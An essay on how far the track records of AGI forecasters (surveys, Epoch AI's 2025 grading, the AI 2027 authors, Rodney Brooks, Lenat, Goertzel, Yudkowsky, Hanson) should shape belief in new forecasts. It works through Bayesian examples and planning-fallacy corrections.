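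- In 2023 Samotsvety, a group of superforecasters with more interest in AI, gave about 28% by 2030.
- In December 2024 the forecasters on Metaculus gave 25% by 2027 and 50% by 2031. As recently as 2020 their median had been 50 years away.

The Metaculus date moved about four decades earlier in four years. If the 2031 date is right, the 2020 forecast was off by about as much as any in Good's record, but it was too late rather than too early. 80,000 Hours notes that some of the 33 superforecasters' predictions about the computing power used in training have already failed, and that Samotsvety and the Metaculus crowd both probably attract people who think AI is very important. Skill at forecasting elections also may not carry over to forecasting AGI.

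Forecasts about the near future can be checked sooner. At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 answered. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared their median answers with the results. Five questions were about benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems.

| Question | At the time | Median forecast | Result |
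|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
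| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the benchmark forecasts were nearly exact and two were too low. The starting scores make the forecasters look somewhat better than they were, because OpenAI's o3 model had raised FrontierMath to 24% and SWE-bench Verified to about 72% before some of them answered. The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Epoch AI calculated that even tripling a more recent revenue figure would have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

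The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and all three ratings rose. Those medians have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. But OpenAI decided the outcomes, so forecasters had to predict the company's judgement as well as its models' abilities.

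These results also bear on whether accuracy on near-term questions helps show whose AGI date to believe. Forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with later dates did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be due to chance.

One reason is that people can agree about benchmarks and disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, a forecaster who at one point had a median of about 2031 for AGI, with Ege Erdil, a company founder who expects it to take decades. Erdil's view rests largely on doubt that high benchmark scores bring AGI close, so a year of high scores wouldn't necessarily count against it. The survey wasn't a good test of views like his because 90% of respondents expected HLMI by 2040, and for most of them "later than 2030" meant the 2030s.

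### AI 2027 and its authors' own marks

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo is its lead author and Lifland is a co-author. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. He added that they gave up some plausibility for detail, since a vaguer story is more likely to be true.

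The AI 2027 scenario was detailed enough to check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the scenario's speed. The group judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace and pointed out some errors. For example, the scenario gave the top American company a lead of three to nine months, but the real lead was two months at most.

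The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. The authors averaged first within categories and then across them, which gives between 58% and 66%. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors prefer the lower figures because 7 of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power, which they consider less important than what the models can do. Because they were grading their own work, their preference for the less flattering figures is somewhat reassuring.

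In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that the score for uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up AI research, was only 17% mostly because they had lowered their estimate of uplift at the start. A study by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had come out after the scenario and suggested that early uplift was smaller than they had assumed.

For example, a driver might think she has covered 40 miles and expect to reach 60 within the hour. If she has actually covered only 25 and reaches 42 an hour later, she has driven 17 miles instead of 20, or 85% of the planned speed. But measured from the 40 miles she thought she had covered, she has gained only 2 miles out of 20, or 10%. In a discussion on its own site, the AI Futures Project called its treatment of uplift "arguably" unfair for this reason. The low score still measures a real error, but that error is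 being wrong about where she was, which is different from being too optimistic about speed.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* moves the scenario's takeoff, the year in which AI goes from writing all the code to far exceeding people, from 2027 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. During 2025, the median dates for full automation of coding moved later, to 2029 for Kokotajlo and the early 2030s for Lifland. Both men wrote down a schedule, measured the shortfall within a year and revised in proportion. In 1990, by contrast, Lenat hardly changed his date for when Cyc would learn by reading, although the system was already far smaller than he had forecast.

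Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by 2027. Two years later, an outside scorecard on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Situational Awareness* (2026), graded eight of the essay's main predictions. It rated three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that models anyone can download would fall behind and fade. The scorecard also lists in advance the evidence that would reverse each verdict, a practice Brooks and OpenAI could usefully copy.

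### Rodney Brooks, a doubter with dates

Many people who doubt that AGI is near give no year, so their forecasts are as hard to prove wrong as those of an optimist who can blame a lack of funding. Brooks is a welcome exception, and he reviews his 2018 predictions every year. In his latest review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he judged that they had held up pretty well, though overall he had been "a little too optimistic".

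Robots are the clearest case. He had said a laboratory might demonstrate a robot delivering a parcel from a van to inside the front door no earlier than 2025, and one that could find its way around almost any American home no earlier than 2026. By January 2026 he had seen neither. Both predictions count as correct under his "no earlier than" rule, but he had clearly expected faster progress.

Brooks's best prediction about AI was riskier because it gave both an earliest and a latest date. He wrote that a generally accepted "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that papers about it already existed. Language models became the next big thing in 2023, and the paper that introduced their basic design dates from 2017. Brooks admits that he had no idea it would be language models and that he was lucky with the year. A strict grader might object that language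 models are a form of deep learning and so did not go beyond it.

In the summer of 2026 he marked seven more predictions, dated from 2026 to 2028, before their dates had passed. Some were safe, such as his prediction that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027, since their share in 2025 was under 8.5%.

Brooks's predictions about driverless taxis are harder to score. He predicted that such services would not operate in 50 of the largest American cities before 2028. Waymo, the leading company, still has people who step in remotely when its cars get stuck. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) counts Waymo anyway, which makes his prediction easier to disprove, and finds that it would still hold. He also predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose where to get in and out before 2032, and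 he lists that prediction as still open. But Waymo's passengers seem to have been doing this for some time. If its cars count as driverless for the first prediction, they should count for the second, and then Brooks's date was at least six years too late.

So even an honest and careful doubter has trouble judging his own dates by a consistent standard. OpenAI had the same kind of freedom when it defined "research intern", since both forecasters decided what their words meant once the result was partly known.

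Brooks's 2018 list has no date for AGI. The nearest entries are a robot that seems as intelligent as a dog, no earlier than 2048, and one that understands people as a six-year-old does, no earlier than 2050. Neither prediction is evidence yet about his judgement on AGI, and neither will be unless somebody builds such a robot before the date he gave.

### Early about some things, late about others

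If people erred in the same direction on AGI as on narrow milestones, one could use their errors on narrow milestones to correct their AGI forecasts. The table shows which way each person or group has erred so far.

| Forecaster | Narrower results | AGI or HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Lenat | Much too early | Not scored |
| Goertzel | Much too early | Too early |
| Musk | Not examined here | Too early |
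| Amodei | Too early about code | Not due |
| Surveyed researchers | Too late about simple Python code | Not due; date moved earlier in 2023 |
| The 421 forecasters | Too low on two benchmarks and revenue, too high on one benchmark and on public concern | Mostly not due |
| *AI 2027*'s authors | Too early overall, though revenue grew faster than they forecast | Not due; dates moved later in 2025 |
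| Brooks | Too early about robots, arguably too late about taxis | Not due |

Only Goertzel and Musk have errors recorded in the last column. Both predicted AGI too early, which is the only kind of error that can be recorded before AGI arrives. The researchers may turn out to have predicted HLMI too late, as they did with Python code.

The middle column suggests that a forecast's error depends about as much on its subject as on the forecaster. Although the 421 forecasters mostly expected HLMI within fifteen years, they underestimated the companies' revenue, and so did *AI 2027*. Brooks expected slow progress with household robots but still overestimated it.

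A single correction, such as doubling every wait Amodei predicts, would therefore be crude. It might suit his next forecast about code at Anthropic, but it has little bearing on how soon a machine could wire a house, one of the tasks in the researchers' survey. The survey's definition of HLMI includes that kind of work, so slow progress in robotics would delay HLMI even if every forecast about software came true on time. It would not necessarily delay AGI defined in terms of intellectual tasks.

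## How much a past record should change belief in a present claim

Suppose someone has twice predicted that AGI was ten years away, was wrong both times, and now makes the same prediction again. A listener could ignore the new prediction or take it as a sign that AGI is further off than they had thought. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows which reaction makes sense. It uses a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

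### A worked calculation

Call AGI "near" if it will arrive within ten years and "far" if it won't. Suppose there are two kinds of forecaster. A discerning forecaster can partly tell the difference, and says "within ten years" with probability 0.8 when AGI is near and 0.2 when it is far. A constant optimist says it with probability 0.9 either way. The listener has no idea which kind is speaking and gives each a 50% chance. Then

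P(claim | near) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.85

P(claim | far) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55

The likelihood ratio is 0.85 / 0.55, or about 1.55. If the listener previously thought there was a 20% chance that AGI was near, the odds were 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.55 gives odds of 0.39, or a probability of about 28%.

Now add the two misses. AGI was far on both earlier occasions, since ten years passed each time without it. A discerning forecaster would make that mistake twice with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and a constant optimist with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The chance that the speaker is discerning therefore falls from 50% to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.81), or about 4.7%. For the third claim,

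P(claim | near) = 0.047 × 0.8 + 0.953 × 0.9 ≈ 0.895

P(claim | far) = 0.047 × 0.2 + 0.953 × 0.9 ≈ 0.867

The likelihood ratio is now about 1.03, and the claim raises the listener's probability from 20% to only 20.5%.

The missed predictions make the new claim almost uninformative, but they don't make it evidence for a late date. Someone who hears the claim first and moves to 28%, then learns about the record, should go back down to 20.5%. They have only lost a reason for thinking AGI is near, though this can feel like learning that it is far away. Dropping from 20% to 10% because a known optimist has made another optimistic prediction would be a mistake.

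If the same person instead said that AGI was more than ten years away, the listener's probability of AGI within ten years should fall to about 16%. This claim changes the probability more than the optimistic one does, because a constant optimist rarely makes it.

The listener's starting figure of 20% has to come from a source other than the speaker. If it came from commentators who had relied on the speaker's forecasts, the speaker's missed predictions are a reason to lower it too. The listener may also think that decades without AGI show that it is hard to build, which is a reason for a lower starting figure whether or not anybody forecast an earlier date.

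The table shows what happens if one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Assumption changed | Belief after the claim, no known misses | Belief after the claim, two misses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 20.5% |
| The listener starts 90% sure that the speaker is discerning | 43% | 24% |
| Both misses came from one mistake, so they count as one | 28% | 22% |
| The optimist says "within ten years" with probability 0.6 when AGI is near and 0.9 when it is far | 24% | 15% |

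Only the last change makes the new claim count against AGI being near. That change describes a leader who is most likely to announce an early date when the work is going badly, perhaps because the project then needs new investors. Such leaders may exist, but identifying them would take evidence that their announcements became more optimistic when their projects were in trouble, not just a list of missed dates.

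The third row is relevant to Lenat and Goertzel, because several of each man's misses came from a single plan. But even one miss removes most of the claim's effect on belief, so the number of independent misses matters less for what to believe now than for how harshly to judge the forecaster.

### Is a record an attack on the person?

People who object to this use of a record often call it ad hominem, meaning that it criticizes the speaker instead of answering the claim. Whether the objection is fair depends on what the speaker is asking others to rely on.

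Suppose a witness says that a car ran a red light. If she has a video, the jury can watch it, and her mistakes about two earlier accidents hardly matter. But if she has only her memory, a lawyer can fairly bring up those mistakes, because the jury can't inspect her memory and has to judge how reliable she is.

A forecast that extends a published trend in test scores is more like the video, because anyone can check the scores, repeat the calculation and get the same result. Yudkowsky's thesis about arguments and authority works best in this situation. Goertzel's date for OpenCog was more like the memory, since by his own account he had no rigorous calculation behind it. A laboratory head who says that unreleased models make an early date likely is also asking for trust.

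Most AGI forecasts combine public evidence with judgement. The trend in test scores may be public, for example, while the belief that high scores will soon lead to AGI is a judgement. A listener can check the public evidence directly and use the speaker's record mainly to assess the judgement. The record still has some bearing on the evidence, because a company can choose which results to publish.

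Even a public argument may be too technical for the person who has to make a decision, as Goldman worried, so that person may still need the past record.

### Dreyfus in 1965

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", a report for the RAND Corporation, that AI work on games, translation and problem solving had started with quick successes and then stalled. He thought people notice what matters in a situation without checking every possibility, and tolerate ambiguity in ways that programs following explicit rules could not.

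Dreyfus's reputation made him seem unlikely to be right. He was a philosopher who had written his dissertation on Heidegger, and he was criticizing some of the most prestigious computer scientists in the country. When Muehlhauser began looking into the episode half a century later, some of the histories he read suggested that Dreyfus was badly misinformed and that AI researchers had been right to ignore him, while others credited him with being correct on many points. Muehlhauser suspected that the first group was right, because he didn't expect much from a critique of AI by somebody with that background.

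After reading the report, he changed his mind and judged its criticisms of 1960s AI methods "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". He also found that AI researchers had hardly responded to it, and that when they did, they often misrepresented its claims in ways anyone could detect by checking the original.

Muehlhauser did not find every outsider persuasive. Mortimer Taube, a librarian, had published a critique in 1961 that relied on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about what formal systems of mathematics can prove. Muehlhauser thought Taube never answered the obvious reply that human brains are intelligent despite the theorem, so machines might be too. He stopped reading after four chapters. Someone who judged only by credentials would probably have dismissed both critics, but Muehlhauser could tell the good one from the bad one by reading them.

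Track records wouldn't have helped much in 1965. Simon's ten-year chess prediction wasn't due until 1967, and Good's earliest central estimate was 1978. In a young field, hardly any forecasts have come due, so outsiders have to judge by arguments or reputations. But prominent researchers agreed less than they seemed to. Dreyfus pointed out that Claude Shannon had suggested in 1961 that tasks such as translation might need a different type of computer, in which no single component had a simple, separate function.

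This case has limits as evidence. Muehlhauser knew how the next fifty years had gone, and he admits that in 1965 he might have missed the point or not read the report at all. Dreyfus wrote carelessly. He often said that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the day, so a critic who read him literally could list many failed predictions. Dreyfus is also famous partly because so much of his critique held up, so he isn't representative of philosophers who criticize computer scientists.

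His argument was about methods and gave no date for AGI. Someone persuaded by it in 1965 would have had good reason to doubt Simon's twenty-year prediction, but would still have had to guess how long finding better methods would take.

### Yudkowsky's early predictions

The debate about Yudkowsky's record concerns his near-certainty that AI will kill everyone, rather than a date, but the same reasoning applies. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel gives six examples but regards only two as fairly clear failures: the 1999 guess about nanotechnology, which Yudkowsky expected to lead to human extinction by default, and the 2001 schedule for his team's AI.

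Three others are matters of argument. Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky was too sure in 2008 that a small team with little computing power would suddenly transform the world, too confident in his early case for AI risk, and too impressed by a theorem about rational choice. The sixth is that, as far as Garfinkel knew, Yudkowsky had not publicly taken this record into account.

The three disputed examples are of little use to an outsider. A reader has to judge an argument to decide whether Yudkowsky overrated it, and a reader who can do that has less need of his record. Some people who replied to the post thought he was right on these points. The two older predictions are more useful because anyone can see that the dates passed.

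These are also the predictions that Yudkowsky's defenders object to most, because he was about twenty when he made them. One defender compared using them to criticizing a person's old high-school essays. Garfinkel raised the problem of age himself but gave several reasons for including the nanotechnology prediction. He argued that Yudkowsky had thought a lot about the subject, and that the belief was very similar to his current one, since both concern a new technology that will soon kill everybody. He also said that it wasn't clear when Yudkowsky had dropped the belief, and that he doesn't think twenty is all that young. In the discussion, he added that few people of that age found an organisation to act on such a belief, so it was hardly a casual opinion.

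The similarity seems the best of these reasons, since a habit of reaching dramatic conclusions could easily persist when the subject changes. Still, more than twenty years separate the two beliefs, and most people's judgement improves over that time. The early prediction might reasonably lower confidence in Yudkowsky's certainty at 42, but by less than in his certainty at 25.

Yudkowsky's defenders also say that he changed his views. His website tells readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person, and he has written about his early mistakes. Another reader replied that disowning a prediction doesn't remove it from the record. Garfinkel thought the writing about mistakes mainly explained why Yudkowsky had been slow to see the danger of AI, not why his forecasts had been wrong. A defender then pointed to a later essay in which Yudkowsky mentions that in 1999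 he gave 2020 as the date for self-improving AI, and says he hadn't yet learned to put probabilities on such things. He partly acknowledges the mistake there, but also argues that hardly anyone was using probabilities that way in 1999.

The dates in the 2001 schedule are followed by a caveat that they are "only a guess" and depend heavily on funding. Garfinkel's post leaves this caveat out. With it, the schedule looks much like one of Goertzel's and is weaker evidence of overconfidence.

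Garfinkel was also accused of cherry-picking, which he admits. He said afterwards that he formed his impression while reading old essays and mailing lists, then used the first examples that came to mind. He defended the selection by saying that many readers already thought very highly of Yudkowsky, who often drew attention to his own successes. One critic replied that he could write an even more damaging post about any other leading figure in the same community.

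If the critic is right, the existence of such a list is only weak evidence of overconfidence. Suppose a determined searcher could compile one for 90% of prolific writers who are badly overconfident and for 60% of those who are not. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5, so a reader who gave a 50% chance that Yudkowsky was badly overconfident would move to 60%. A list drawn from everything he wrote, including his successful predictions, could move the reader much further in either direction.

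Garfinkel later conceded that he had not given enough support for his main conclusion, that Yudkowsky's risk estimates deserve no more weight than those of other established researchers. He had presented evidence on one side without weighing it against Yudkowsky's long experience of the subject. He still thought Yudkowsky's record suggested a substantial bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions.

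Richard Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident and gave an example of correcting for it, in which Yudkowsky is 90% sure of some key claims and other researchers give them 10%. If Yudkowsky is overconfident by a factor of two, the 90% becomes 45%. A listener who gives this corrected view 30% of the weight and the other researchers 70% ends up at 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 20%. That is twice the figure for someone who ignores Yudkowsky, which Ngo considers a small difference given how uncertain everything else is.

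Another participant objected that the difference can be enormous. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, work to prevent other catastrophes matters in only one future in 10,000, while at 50% it matters in half of them. Each point seems right for some decisions. A small correction probably won't change whether someone reads Yudkowsky's arguments, but it could change how a charity divides its money.

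### Hanson's praise of Cyc and Goertzel's failed companies

Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate was Robin Hanson, an economist who writes about the future of AI. In "I Heart Cyc", an essay included in the collected debate, Hanson called Lenat's case for entering knowledge by hand reasonable. Garfinkel cites this praise in a footnote to his post as a failed prediction or piece of analysis by Hanson.

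Hanson had endorsed the ideas that an AI system's knowledge matters more than the cleverness of its design, and that people would have to write that knowledge down for it. Garfinkel says that Hanson's emphasis on computing power and content fits the past decade of AI better than Yudkowsky's emphasis on a few deep insights. Language models needed enormous amounts of content, so Hanson's first idea holds up fairly well. But they got that content by training on text that people had written for other purposes, so his second idea does not hold up.

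Hanson shouldn't get full credit for the first idea, though. One reader of the debate thought Hanson's view implied that AI would need much custom engineering for different skills, in which case deep learning should have surprised him too. Hanson also praised Cyc in 2008, fourteen years after the date by which Lenat had expected it to learn by reading, so he had more evidence of trouble than Lenat had at the start. By 2011 he acknowledged that Cyc still didn't learn fast and that Lenat might have sought the wrong content or format.

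The praise counts against Hanson's judgement of methods, but mainly his judgement of whether hand-entered knowledge would lead to learning. He gave no date or probability, and approval is weaker evidence than a missed forecast. The praise would be an odd reason to dismiss his views on a different question, such as how quickly the economy will change after AGI arrives.

A similar argument treats a founder's business results as a kind of track record, because a company is a bet on its founder's forecasts. Goertzel founded Webmind and Novamente on his own expectations of how AI would develop, and neither succeeded. In an online discussion of AI forecasts, one participant contrasted him with Elon Musk, arguing that Musk's successes in several industries showed he could judge where a technology was heading and when.

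A person who stakes a company on a forecast has usually thought harder about it than someone who is just asked to name a year. But companies fail for so many reasons that failure is only weak evidence that the forecast was wrong. If 80% of AI companies with a mistaken view of the future fail, and 70% of those with a correct view also fail, then a failure favors the view being mistaken by a likelihood ratio of only 0.8 / 0.7, or about 1.14.

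The participant who made the argument also gave a reason to doubt it. Webmind worked on search and classification at about the same time as Google, and he thought Google later became much like what Webmind was trying to be. If so, Goertzel saw where the technology was going but was wrong about the timing, or couldn't run the company well enough to get there. Musk's case doesn't support the argument either, since he succeeded in business and still predicted AGI too early.

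### Correcting the date by the usual overrun

A listener could lengthen an optimist's schedule rather than ignore it. If someone's projects usually take twice as long as promised, a promise of three years becomes an estimate of six. The case for this comes from research on the planning fallacy.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their honors theses. The students also gave two other dates, one assuming everything went as well as it possibly could and one assuming everything went as badly as it possibly could.

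| | Average number of days |
|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 |
| Realistic prediction | 33.9 |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 |
| Actual time | 55.5 |

On average, the theses took about 1.6 times as long as the students predicted, and longer than their worst-case estimates. Only about 30% of the students finished by the date they had given as realistic. Even a project leader's pessimistic date may therefore be too early.

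The same paper reports further experiments on why this happens. Students who thought aloud while predicting talked mostly about their plans and rarely about how earlier work had gone. When they explained past delays, they tended to blame outside events that were unlikely to happen again. Goertzel's account of the investor who withdrew from Webmind is an explanation of this kind, although the investor really did withdraw. The bias disappeared when the researchers asked students to connect their past experience to the current task.

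By contrast, observers overestimated how long other people would take to finish. Critics of project leaders are also observers. Their distance from the project helps them remember past delays, but it could also lead them to overcorrect.

In reference class forecasting, the forecaster picks a set of similar past projects, finds out how far each one overran its forecast, and adjusts the new forecast by the overrun that matches how much certainty the planner wants. Bent Flyvbjerg helped to prepare guidance for the British transport department in 2004 that applied this method to the cost of railways. Under this guidance, a planner who would accept a 50% risk of going over budget should add 40% to the estimate, and one who would accept only a 20% risk should add 57%.

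This works for railways because the class contains many finished projects. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who named the planning fallacy with Amos Tversky, often told a story about a class with many unfinished projects. He was on a team in Israel writing a school course on decision making, and its members estimated that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. The expert realized that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years, though his own estimate had been as hopeful as everyone else's. The team took another eight years.

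Multiplying the original estimate by four would have given almost exactly the right answer, but it would have left out the 40% chance that there would never be a course. A better correction has two parts:

P(done by time t) = P(ever done) × P(done by t, if ever done)

Suppose a leader promises a result in four years. In the reference class, 60% of projects eventually finished, and half of those took no more than twice as long as planned. The chance of a result within eight years is then 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, so doubling the schedule and expecting the result in year eight would be far too optimistic.

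Past AGI projects don't provide enough finishing times to correct a new schedule. On a strict definition of AGI, no project has finished, so there are no finishing times to average. Lenat predicted that Cyc would begin learning mostly by reading within ten years, and it had not done so after thirty-nine, so the ratio of actual to predicted time is at least 3.9. Multiplying a new ten-year schedule by 3.9 would treat Cyc as though it had succeeded in year thirty-nine. On a loose definition, one of today's systems might count as the first to finish, but one finishing time is not enough to estimate a distribution.

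Past failures don't show that a project has no chance of ever finishing. If ten comparable projects each had a 26% chance of success, all ten would still fail about 5% of the time. Ten failures therefore can't confidently rule out any chance of success below about one in four, even if the eleventh project resembles the first ten.

Smaller results are a more promising basis for a multiplier, since leaders do eventually deliver some of them, but the overruns vary a great deal. OpenAI met its date for a research intern by its own account, while Lenat's 5 million entries took at least eight times as long as he had allowed. A grader would need several finished milestones of similar length and difficulty from the same leader to calculate a useful multiplier. That multiplier would apply to the leader's next milestone of that kind, but not to a forecast for the whole field, because rivals may deliver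 the result while the leader's own project is still late.

### When the old record stops applying

In the calculation, a leader's missed predictions affect belief in a new claim only by showing what kind of forecaster the leader is. A change in the project matters if it makes the new claim depend more on whether AGI is near. Many changes that improve a project don't do this.

Changing methods removes the source of a leader's past errors if they came from one mistaken assumption that the new method drops, such as Lenat's belief that reading would become easy once Cyc knew enough. It doesn't help if the leader names an early date for every design. Goertzel has changed systems several times, so the useful comparison is between his first estimates for each one. A leader who has learned from an earlier system should allow more time for the same stage of the next, or explain why that stage has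 become easier.

New evidence can make a past record matter even less. If a forecaster used to rely on intuition and now extends a public trend, a listener can check the trend and mostly disregard the old dates. But everyone in the field sees the same progress, and someone who always predicts early dates will cite it too. It helps to ask forecasters, preferably before a result is known, what result would make them give a later date. The *AI 2027* forecasters moved their dates later when progress in 2025 fell short of their scenario, which suggests that their dates depended at least partly on the evidence.

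New funding makes a leader's past missed predictions less relevant to a present one only if lack of money caused the misses. Before the money arrives, the leader should state the amount needed and the first result it will pay for. If the money comes and that result is still late, lack of money was probably not the main obstacle. A leader who then says more money is needed may be right, but the change makes the funding explanation harder to test.

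To check that a change is real, a listener can look for signs that the leader would have had trouble producing without it:

- a written account of what was wrong with the old estimate, specific enough that someone could apply it to the new one
- dated documents from before the new forecast, such as code, budgets or staff lists, that show the change
- confirmation from people who don't work for the project and don't invest in it
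- a near-term result, due within a year or so, that the old approach could not have produced.

A listener will often be unsure whether the change is real. Suppose there is an even chance that it is, and that the speaker's chance of being discerning returns to 50% if the change is real and stays at 4.7% if it isn't. The average is about 27%, which gives the new claim a likelihood ratio of about 1.23 and raises the belief that AGI is near from 20% to between 23% and 24%. If the near-term result then arrives on time, the listener has a reason to raise that belief further.
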